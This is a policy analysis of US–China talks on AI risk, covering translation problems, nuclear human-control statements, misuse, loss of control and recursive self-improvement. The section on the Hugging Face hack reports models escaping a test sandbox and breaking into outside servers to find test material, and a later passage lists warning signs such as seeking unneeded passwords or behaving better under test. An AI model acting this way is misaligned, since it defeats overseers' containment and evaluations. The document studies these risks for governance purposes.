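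The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese proposal for talks on "AI *anquan* incidents" covers both hackers who steal a model and a model that deletes a hospital's records by mistake. If the American translator writes "security incidents", the English version covers the theft but probably not the deletion, while "safety incidents" probably does the reverse. The choice may also decide whether Washington sends intelligence officials or people who test models. The Chinese delegation may not notice that the Americans have agreed to discuss only one kind of incident.

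Translation from English into Chinese widens the topic. If Americans propose discussing "AI safety" and mean the behaviour of frontier models, Chinese ministries may prepare for a much larger discussion, because the Chinese phrase can also cover data protection, online content and national security. Translation can also hide a change of policy. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but Chinese usually uses the same word for "safety" and "security".

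Negotiators can avoid the trouble by writing both English words, by describing the event they mean, such as "a model acting against its operator's instructions", or by using neither word. Neither Washington passage contains "safety" or "security", although CBS News used "safety" in its headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A reader who saw only that headline might think the two governments had agreed to warn each other mainly about accidents.

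### Whether vague wording is worth the price

Vague wording lets governments agree to talk before they agree on what worries them. If the negotiators in Washington had insisted on naming loss of control, they might have lost the whole item, since both governments had recently criticised calls to restrict AI development. "Risks related to AI" was also broad enough to cover the agenda that Bessent described in November, which included testing and human judgment, so nobody had to renegotiate the wording.

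The drawback is that either side can later deny that a topic was covered. The two sides' different accounts of the name "super intelligence" show how quickly this can happen even over something minor, and a dispute about an incident would matter more. Suppose an American company's agent gets into a Chinese hospital's network, and American officials learn of it but don't warn China. When China complains, they could answer that the intrusion was too small to count as an incident, and nothing in either text would prove them wrong.

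Vague wording does less harm in a dialogue than in the incident channel. If a delegate calls a topic out of bounds in a dialogue, the other side loses one conversation and can try again at the next meeting. An official deciding whether to use the incident channel may have only minutes. It therefore seems reasonable to start the dialogue with vague wording, but the channel needs definitions before anyone can rely on it.

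A middle course is to keep the broad phrase and add examples, as in "risks related to AI, including loss of control". Officials could then cite the text when they raise a named topic, and they could still raise others. But the list can also make the topics it omits harder to raise. If one government asks to include recursive self-improvement and the other refuses, the refusal becomes part of the negotiating history, and anyone who raises the subject later will hear that the two sides considered it and left it out.

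## The topics both sides accepted: human control of weapons and misuse by non-state actors

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both accepted two fairly specific AI topics for official talks, human control of weapons and misuse by non-state actors. They had a joint sentence on human control of nuclear weapons and, by the American account, a broader understanding about military decisions. They had no joint text on misuse, but Bessent had made preventing it the purpose of the talks and Xi had proposed guarding against it together.

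### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the ...". Sullivan calls this their first substantive joint statement on the dangers AI poses to national security.

He attributes the long negotiation to the difficulty with Russia and to Chinese officials' general distrust of American proposals for reducing risk. He considers the result significant because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing hard over AI.

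Sullivan worked for the president who made the statement, so he has an interest in its reputation. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the statement more modestly. In their view, the two governments negotiated over when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Each wanted humans to decide on nuclear use for its own reasons. That would explain why nobody asked for inspections. It also means the statement probably changed little in how either country controls its weapons. Its value is mainly diplomatic, because each government can now quote the other's public position back to it.

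### What the statement leaves out

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, the functions of nuclear command, control and communications systems also include situational awareness, planning, force management and the execution of commands. AI could take over much of this work without contradicting the statement, as long as a person still makes the final decision.

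The most obvious gap in the Lima statement is that it doesn't cover AI in missile warning. Suppose one model detects forty incoming missiles in satellite data, another recommends a response, and the president has eight minutes to decide. He would make the decision himself, as the statement requires, but all his information about the attack would come from software.

RSIS gives several reasons why such software might be wrong. Developers have little data to train it on, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could tamper with the training data, for example to make the system ignore certain threats. Officers under pressure may trust a model's recommendation too easily because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

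The text also does not cover planning and targeting. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, warns that faster operations may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. If a model drew up the president's three options, he would choose among them but would have had no part in deciding which options to leave out.

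Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's analysis of large streams of data. The US military evidently doesn't think human control requires keeping AI out of its nuclear command, though the commander's statement doesn't mean that AI issues missile warnings or picks targets.

Conventional weapons are not covered at all, although the line between them and nuclear weapons is not always clear. In October 2024, a month before Lima, the previous American commander said AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively.

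France and Britain already have a broader policy of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" would cover the warning software in the example, because that software supplies the information the president acts on.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The November 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi seemed to extend human control beyond nuclear weapons, but this depends largely on Bessent's account. In the CNBC interview that AsiaOne carried, he described the understanding in three slightly different ways:

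- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones, and Bessent did not define "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the Lima text. An officer who approves a list of 300 targets in ten minutes is involved, but she has only two seconds to consider each one. The last version applies only to the launch of an operation, so a general could order an attack and let the drones select their own targets.

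BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short item on a financial news site, gives a broader and weaker account of the meeting. It reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and adds that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so he did not mean general regulation.

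The Chinese readout confirms only part of this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This covers weapons, so it is compatible with Bessent's account. But Xi had used much the same phrase in Washington in September, and Xinhua presents it as his own proposal rather than as something the two presidents agreed. The readout does not mention military decisions or guardrails. It says Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

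The Chinese text is therefore good evidence that the presidents discussed human control, but poor evidence that they agreed on a rule for military operations. Beijing may have left the understanding out because it was only oral, or because Chinese officials remember the conversation differently. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Officials can quote the wording from Lima, but for Shenzhen they have only Bessent's television interview.

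### Two ways to build on Lima

Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, proposed two ways to build on the nuclear statement. According to the summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the horizontal way is to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to take the principle to the United Nations. In the vertical way, China and the United States would work out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks.

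Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so the vertical approach depends on "red lines" that both countries can accept. A hypothetical example is a rule that no AI system may raise the alert level of nuclear forces until officers have checked the warning against a separate sensor. This rule would close part of the gap in the Lima agreement, but to negotiate it, each side would have to reveal something about how its warning system works. RSIS notes that nuclear-armed states have consistently avoided disclosing such details.

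If Bessent described Shenzhen correctly, the presidents applied the principle to more kinds of military action but did not add other countries or more detail, so they followed neither of Sun's routes.

### The UN vote on AI in nuclear command

Mexico tried something close to the horizontal approach at the United Nations in 2025. The General Assembly's disarmament committee passed Mexico's resolution in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

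The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the Lima statement and urges other states to make similar declarations. The United States voted against the resolution even though it quotes the US government's own words, and China did not support it either.

RSIS reports the reasons that several nuclear powers gave:

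- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command.
- Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to take up the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other major nuclear powers.
- Pakistan thought the text missed risks outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and how much they disclose.

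The resolution also goes much further than the two presidents did in Lima. They had mentioned only human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they would maintain that control and oversight. For the American command that already uses AI to analyse data, this could mean explaining who checks the analysis and how.

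The United States may also have voted against the nuclear resolution partly because it dislikes UN rules on AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime". But Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution, despite their broad policy of human control, so the change of government in Washington cannot explain all of the opposition.

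On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Most of the support for resolutions of this kind comes from countries without nuclear weapons.

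A smaller group might do better. Britain and France have already announced a policy, so they could join the Lima statement without giving anything up. Russia is more difficult, because its stated objection leaves room for a discussion among nuclear powers but may have been a polite way to delay. The five major nuclear powers do not reject the subject entirely, since all have funded a new centre on AI and security at the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

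### Why both governments fear misuse

A state that attacks another with a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack risks retaliation against its cities, armed forces and economy. A terrorist group may have nothing comparable to lose. Governments have relied partly on the difficulty of such attacks to keep these groups from causing mass deaths, because few of them could recruit the necessary scientists and programmers. A capable AI model could supply some of the missing skill.

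Sullivan expects terrorists to threaten both the United States and China, for example with cyberattacks that paralyse infrastructure and drones that strike with little warning. Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre in Beijing also lists the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors as a risk that crosses borders. Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, said in October 2026 that armed groups already use AI to plan and supply their operations.

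The two governments also have some experience working together against crime. In Shenzhen, Xi said their cooperation against drugs and against telephone and online fraud had produced results and could go deeper. An official who wants to discuss criminals' use of AI can present the topic as an extension of that work.

AI models that find software flaws made misuse by non-state actors an urgent subject in 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an intruder can exploit. The program's maker can't fix a mistake it doesn't know about, so whoever finds it first has an advantage. A model that finds many vulnerabilities quickly could give a small criminal group access that once required a team of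 specialists.

MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. The Chinese think-tank essay on the case for joint leadership, published the day Trump arrived in Beijing, also cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI capabilities were advancing.

But Mythos also revealed a conflict between the two sides' interests. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. By July this programme, Project Glasswing, included 150 organisations in 15 countries. None were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still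 limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

To Washington, restricting access to Mythos looks like a way to keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it, but the restriction also shuts out a bank in Shanghai that criminals might attack. The bank benefits when a software maker releases a fix, but it cannot use Mythos to look for flaws in programs it wrote itself. Although MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, they want to keep the subject off the agenda because granting access is politically impossible in Washington. American companies' complaints that Chinese rivals copy their models add to the resistance there.

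### Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks

The use of AI in biological, chemical or nuclear attacks is easier for the United States and China to discuss than its use in cyberattacks. Both countries belong to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so neither has to defend a right to use them. Neither gains if a terrorist releases a pathogen, because it may spread to their own populations whatever the original target. An American delegate can also tell a Chinese delegate that a model refuses to help design a pathogen, since that information gives China no new means of attack.

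Biology also raises some suspicion, since American and Chinese officials have each accused the other country's laboratories of being the source of COVID-19. If asked about dangerous biology, a Chinese delegate might respond by asking about American military research. But the two sides can at least discuss a terrorist working in a rented laboratory without describing anything their own armed forces openly do.

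The two governments also attack each other in cyberspace. Intelligence services break into foreign networks, and they may keep software flaws secret to use them. Suppose an American AI model finds a flaw in a program that controls power stations in both countries. If American officials tell China, Chinese engineers can repair their power stations, but Chinese intelligence can also attack any American station that has not yet installed the repair. If American officials say nothing, criminals may find the flaw and use it against both countries.

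The same model can be used for defence and attack, so questions about it sound like espionage. A Chinese official who asks how well Mythos finds flaws may want to know how much time Chinese banks have to prepare, but he is also asking about a capability that the National Security Agency might use against China. Bessent himself linked defence and attack after Shenzhen, when he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

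Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines for cyber operations that use AI, as well as for biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase of the talks and favour a modest exchange of methods. Their proposal seems more realistic for cyberattacks, because a red line would restrict the governments' own operations as well as those of criminals.

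Open-source models limit the discussion of every kind of misuse. Users can change them without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. Stopping publication of the most dangerous models would be difficult because almost all Chinese models are open, and Chinese companies rely on this to spread their technology at home and abroad. The Trump administration encourages American open models too. The two governments can agree that terrorists should not have these models and still allow companies to publish them. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore suggest joint work on making such models more secure, and warn Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict them.

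### What makes a topic acceptable

These cases suggest four features that help a topic onto an official agenda.

One condition is that both countries would suffer if the danger became real, and neither could expect to gain from it. An accidental nuclear launch and a terrorist attack with a pathogen meet this condition. Cyberattacks meet it only when neither state is behind them.

Officials can discuss the topic without revealing secrets. The presidents could affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons without describing any command system, whereas the General Assembly asked for published policies.

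Neither country has to give up a technology or slow its development. The Lima statement leaves both militaries free to use AI almost anywhere else in their nuclear forces.

Each government already follows, or says it follows, the policy that the joint text would set out. Ministries can therefore approve the text without first settling a policy disagreement at home.

| | Shared loser | Little to disclose | No limit on capability | Existing policy |
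|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use (Lima) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Biological misuse by terrorists | yes | mostly | yes, if open models stay out | yes |
| Cyberattacks by criminals | partly | no | yes, if state operations stay out | partly |
| Human control of nuclear command systems (UN) | yes | no | partly | partly |

The features come from a handful of cases, so they may fit those cases better than new ones. They also overlap, because a limit on capability usually needs verification, which means disclosure, and governments rarely have an existing policy of limiting themselves.

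### A topic that failed: rules for autonomous weapons

Binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are a useful test because governments have discussed them for years. Uncontrolled autonomous weapons were also on the reported shortlist before the Beijing summit, but Bessent left them out when he described the coming talks.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have wide support at the United Nations. A 2024 resolution passed in committee by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In the final vote, Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it and China abstained. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

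UN talks the following month ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition had weakened it, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's version of the same news agency report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also names the United States among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the text. The topic stayed on the UN's agenda, but the governments left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

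Judging by the four features, human control of weapons should have been a hard topic to agree on. A country with better autonomous weapons expects to win battles with them, so these weapons do not obviously leave every country worse off. Inspectors would need to know how a weapon chooses its targets, and a software update could change that after they had left. The rules are meant to limit a capability. Existing policy is the least clear of the four features, because a government can support human judgment in principle and still reject a legal definition of it.

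Autonomous weapons do badly on nearly every feature, so that case cannot show which feature matters most. The UN resolution on nuclear command is more informative because it concerns the same danger to the same people as the Lima statement. The main differences are that it asks for more disclosure and covers more of what militaries want to do with AI. This suggests that a shared danger is not enough for agreement, though the setting may also matter. In Lima the two presidents could choose their own wording, while at the United Nations their governments had to vote on a text that Mexico drafted.

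The Shenzhen understanding and the weakened UN commitment on autonomous weapons came in the same week. The American positions on the two are compatible if "involved" has the narrow meaning that Bessent's words allow, where a person orders the operation but the weapons may choose their own targets.

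## Loss of control and recursive self-improvement: how far official agendas have gone

By late 2026 Bessent and Xi had each raised loss of control in their own words, but no joint text from the US–China talks named it. Both countries had, however, signed the multilateral Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which refers to problems of control. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has received less official attention. Scientists and laboratory employees have asked for limits on it, but even news reports of Bessent's agenda do not mention it.

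### Scientists' red lines and a Chinese framework

Scientists from both countries took up these topics before their governments first met in Geneva. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement set out red lines, meaning things no AI system should be able to do. According to the Asia Society, the Chinese signatories of the red-lines statements include Andrew Yao, who won computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University.

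The dialogues are unofficial, so the statements are not binding. But some of the Chinese participants have standing in China. Yao, for example, also backed the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Asia Society considers this group the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that a government channel would need. It also says that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with the group.

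Loss of control had appeared in a Chinese government document by September 2025, and possibly a year earlier. On 15 September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee and the national computer emergency centre issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. The Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of the risks from frontier models.

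The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Its lack of legal force may matter less for diplomacy than for safety. A Chinese delegate who wants to discuss loss of control can cite a document from his own government's technical bodies, and an American can ask how those bodies would grade a particular failure, without either having to argue first that the risk exists.

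### The case for a shared risk

In April 2026 three American researchers travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to argue that loss of control threatens both countries. Steven Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, had served on the National Security Council staff. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, once ran AI strategy at a Pentagon office. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. During the six-day trip they spoke at two conferences and met researchers, officials and industry representatives in private (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*).

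Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how developers might use several layers of monitoring, research into a model's inner workings, and other AI systems to supervise systems too complex for people to oversee alone.

Kelly presented a method called indications and warning, which his institute had adapted from intelligence work. Analysts decide in advance which observable signs would come before an event, then watch for them. For example, an army might cancel leave and move field hospitals towards the border before an invasion. Signs of an approaching loss of control might include a model seeking passwords it doesn't need for its task, or behaving better whenever it recognises a test. (These examples are not from the institute's list.) The approach suits talks between rivals because two governments could compare lists of signs without showing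 each other any model.

Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Theirs is the only account of their private meetings, and it doesn't report what any Chinese official said. The visit also can't explain why loss of control was on the reported shortlist for the Beijing summit. While the group was still in China, the *Wall Street Journal* described a standing effort within the Trump administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

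Chinese scholars made a similar case in the days around the summit. The essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A danger this broad concerns more than the technology ministry. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed that the two countries assess loss of control over AI agents along with terrorist misuse and deepfakes. Cai Cuihong of Fudan listed loss of control in autonomous systems alongside fraud and attacks on infrastructure.

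China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was less specific. Before the summit he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", which could be read as including loss of control but did not commit Beijing to raising it.

### Loss of control after the Hugging Face hack

The hack of Hugging Face in July gave officials an actual case to discuss. Zhong Yan (2026) described it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had loosened the models' safety restrictions but had not given them direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compared them to an exam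 candidate who searches the teacher's office for the answers.

The commentary describes loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real. It also quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. The commentary blames the whole American approach, which in its view leaves AI to the market and gives too little attention to safety, whereas Bessent later blamed OpenAI's management.

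A week before the commentary, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi had called for attention to AI's "inherent and secondary risks" and for AI to remain under human control. This translation comes from *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute. The Chinese word behind "secondary", *yansheng* (衍生), can also mean "derived". Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How to draw boundaries for agents?", 2026) reports that Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, uses the word for cases in which an agent does something that people neither expected nor authorised, even though the technology has no defect. If Xi meant the word in this sense, he was describing loss of control. But Fang's definition, given in November, is one expert's usage and doesn't establish what Xi meant in July.

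Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways, the Center for American Progress reports. Two delegations could therefore agree to discuss loss of control and then find that one meant an AI agent that resists shutdown while the other meant false information spreading online.

China's minister of state security also published an essay in September, before the New York meeting, on six main AI risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Center for American Progress argues that the Party has its own reason to worry about control, because a rogue system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. It thinks Beijing probably fears a hastily released American model more than a Chinese one. If this outside inference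 is right, China has a selfish reason to ask Washington about the safety of American laboratories. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were warning about.

Shortly before the New York talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took to be China's conditions. CCTV asked Washington to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to show that any rules would apply to American companies too. It also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to take up the first condition and agree on a narrow definition of a genuine threat. It also proposed starting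 with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face hack, and a joint statement by Trump and Xi on misalignment and loss of control.

The presidents did agree on a channel for AI incidents, another of the institute's proposals, but they issued no such statement.

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published a much more strongly worded article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), by a writer who signs as Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival.

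Researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise in AI capabilities, usually driven by AI that improves AI. The Chinese term in the article, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is looser. In the blog post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean a "burst" of intelligence. Such a burst need not involve self-improvement.

There is also a dispute over whether the article signals a change of policy. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others may see it as the journal's own view. Editors of a Party journal are unlikely to print a warning about human extinction by accident. *Qiushi*'s website reran the passage on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance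 face?"), but that piece is an extract from the first, so it shows only that the editors were still comfortable with the wording after the summit.

The rest of Qing Yuan's article is cautious, and it is a better guide to policy than the warning, which takes up one sentence in a long discussion that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan does not call for slower development, but recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust through practical projects. Following this advice would postpone talks on the danger that Qing Yuan describes as a threat to survival.

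The article therefore gives Chinese officials and scholars more freedom to mention extinction, since they can now cite a Party journal, but it is weak evidence that Beijing will propose the subject to Washington. Similar wording from the Foreign Ministry or He Lifeng would be stronger evidence, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains only Xi's familiar phrase about human control. Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but he did not name the danger either.

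### Recursive self-improvement outside the official talks

The scientists' Beijing statement of 2024 includes a red line on recursive self-improvement. Under it, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This would still allow the use of AI in AI research. Engineers could, for example, ask a model to design its successor, as long as people decided whether to go ahead.

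Fang proposed much the same rule in China's policy debate in November 2026, a day after the Shenzhen summit. One of his four principles for AI safety is that AI may improve itself but may not approve its own evolution. He would also forbid AI to rewrite its final goals, expand its own permissions, or gather resources in a loop that feeds its own growth. Fang was speaking at a conference of computer scientists, not for the government, but the similarity suggests that researchers in both countries can support requiring human approval.

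In the United States, the demand for official action came from inside the industry. By early September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate their pace, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of coordinating to slow down "as needed".

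The letter did not specify how pacing would work, which probably made it easier to sign but left officials without a proposal to put to another government. On 8 September, less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng, Bessent rejected the most drastic version, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. His remark doesn't rule out milder forms of pacing, such as a longer testing period.

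Chinese company leaders discuss RSI openly, but mostly as a goal. The blogger jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls RSI "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AI that matches human abilities, but not in AI that far exceeds them. If so, they may see RSI as an efficient way to build a better product. If a Chinese ministry asked these companies for advice, they might say there was nothing unusual to negotiate about.

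*Qiushi* comes closer to the subject than either government's account of the talks. Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", and that older assessment methods cannot predict the limits of what these agents can do. But "self-evolution" does not necessarily mean that a system builds its successor, and might refer to an agent that learns from its mistakes in tasks such as booking flights.

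In an analysis written before the New York meeting, the Asia Society expects the two countries to begin with risks that both already recognise, with misuse in cybersecurity and biosecurity as the minimum. Among these risks, it puts biological, nuclear and radiological ones ahead of cyberattacks. RSI and loss of control would follow only "in the most optimistic scenario", in a process lasting at least one to two years.

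Bessent mentioned runaway agents earlier than this ranking suggests. A hack by an AI agent is both a cyberattack and a control failure, so loss of control could enter the talks through a topic that was already acceptable. Recursive self-improvement has had no comparable incident. When AI speeds up research, people outside the company may not notice, and there may be no victim to complain.

### Five parts of RSI that officials could discuss

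"Recursive self-improvement" is a difficult agenda item partly because it combines several questions, some about definitions and others about confidential information. Officials could discuss at least five of these questions separately, and each would require a different amount of disclosure.

They could start with a definition. If a laboratory uses a model to write code for experiments that its engineers have designed, most people would call that ordinary software development. If the model trains a successor and decides when it is good enough to take over, most would call that recursive self-improvement. An intermediate case, in which the model writes the code and also chooses the experiments, is open to argument. Zhipu's "fully self-training" model is also hard to classify, because the phrase might describe a system that runs the whole process or one that only produces its own training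 data.

The governments could agree on a definition while disclosing almost nothing about particular models, because they could use invented cases like these three. But a delegation that fought to exclude the second case would give the others a reason to suspect that its own companies were already doing what the case describes.

Officials could next compare **measures of how much AI research AI does**. The most obvious one, the share of code that AI writes, can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose engineers on a 100-day project spend 40 days writing code and 60 waiting for experiments to run. If AI writes nearly all the code and makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 4 days and the project takes 64, so research is only about 1.6 times as fast. A government worried about sudden progress would want to know how much faster research has become, who chooses the experiments, and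 how long each new model takes to produce.

The two sides could compare measurement methods without sharing any results. The results would show which laboratories were speeding up and by how much. They are also commercial secrets, and each government would first have to get them from its companies, which the expertise-authority gap makes harder. Each government could instead report broad ranges for its whole industry. A rival would then learn less about any one company, but would also find it harder to notice if one were far ahead of the rest.

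A **notice that a system has crossed a threshold** would be a single message rather than a regular report. The governments might agree, for example, to tell each other when a model first designs, trains and tests a more capable successor without engineers' help. Kelly's indications and warning method, which is meant to identify signs of a crisis before it happens, could help them choose the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology developed the method for loss of control, but it could also cover recursive self-improvement, whose signs could include shortening intervals between models or engineers no longer reviewing experiments.

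The sender would have to disclose that one of its laboratories had reached the threshold, and roughly when. This information is very sensitive, because Chinese officials who received such a notice from Washington might conclude that they were about to fall behind, and tell their laboratories to speed up or their spies to find out more. The sender would have to trust that the warning would lead to caution instead. Silence would also be hard to interpret, because the other government might have nothing to report, might not know what its companies were doing, or might be hiding what it knew. The channel agreed in September would not clearly cover these notices, since a model that successfully builds its successor as instructed has not caused an incident.

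**Required human approval** involves less disclosure. Each government could make its own companies obtain a person's consent before an AI system trains a more capable one, and then show the other side the text of the rule without revealing what any model can do. The scientists' red line and Fang's principle already provide similar wording, and Xi could present the rule as applying his demand for human control.

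Requiring approval might not achieve much. In the hypothetical company in the first section, the engineers approved the plan at every stage and still lost control, because the managers had let one model test the next. They would have complied with a simple approval rule. A stricter rule might require testers who did not rely on the model under review, but a foreign government could check this only by seeing test records or meeting the testers. Both governments would also need new powers. CAISI cannot stop a release, let alone an internal experiment. The Chinese regulator registers AI services, so a model used only inside a laboratory might never come before it.

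**Limits on pace** would require the most disclosure. One version would set a minimum testing period between model generations. In the hypothetical company, the third model could not have started work on the fourth until the safety team had spent its two months testing the third. Another version would cap the computing power a company may use for automated research.

For either limit, a government would have to show when its laboratories began and finished their training runs, how much computing power they used, and what their models were doing at the time. Otherwise, a company could rename the forbidden work or move it to a data centre unknown to inspectors. The records would also reveal the company's research plans. No other item on the list depends so heavily on this kind of verification.

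The Center for American Progress proposes approaching the question of pace indirectly, through a working group in which the United States and China explain how they already use tests and restrictions to slow the release of risky models. The United States could describe the limits it put on Mythos, and China could describe its security assessments, most of which are already public. The center also wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control, because it argues that these techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. Companies may disagree, because a method that makes a model reliably follow instructions also makes it a better product.

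## Why governments call these topics speculative or sensitive

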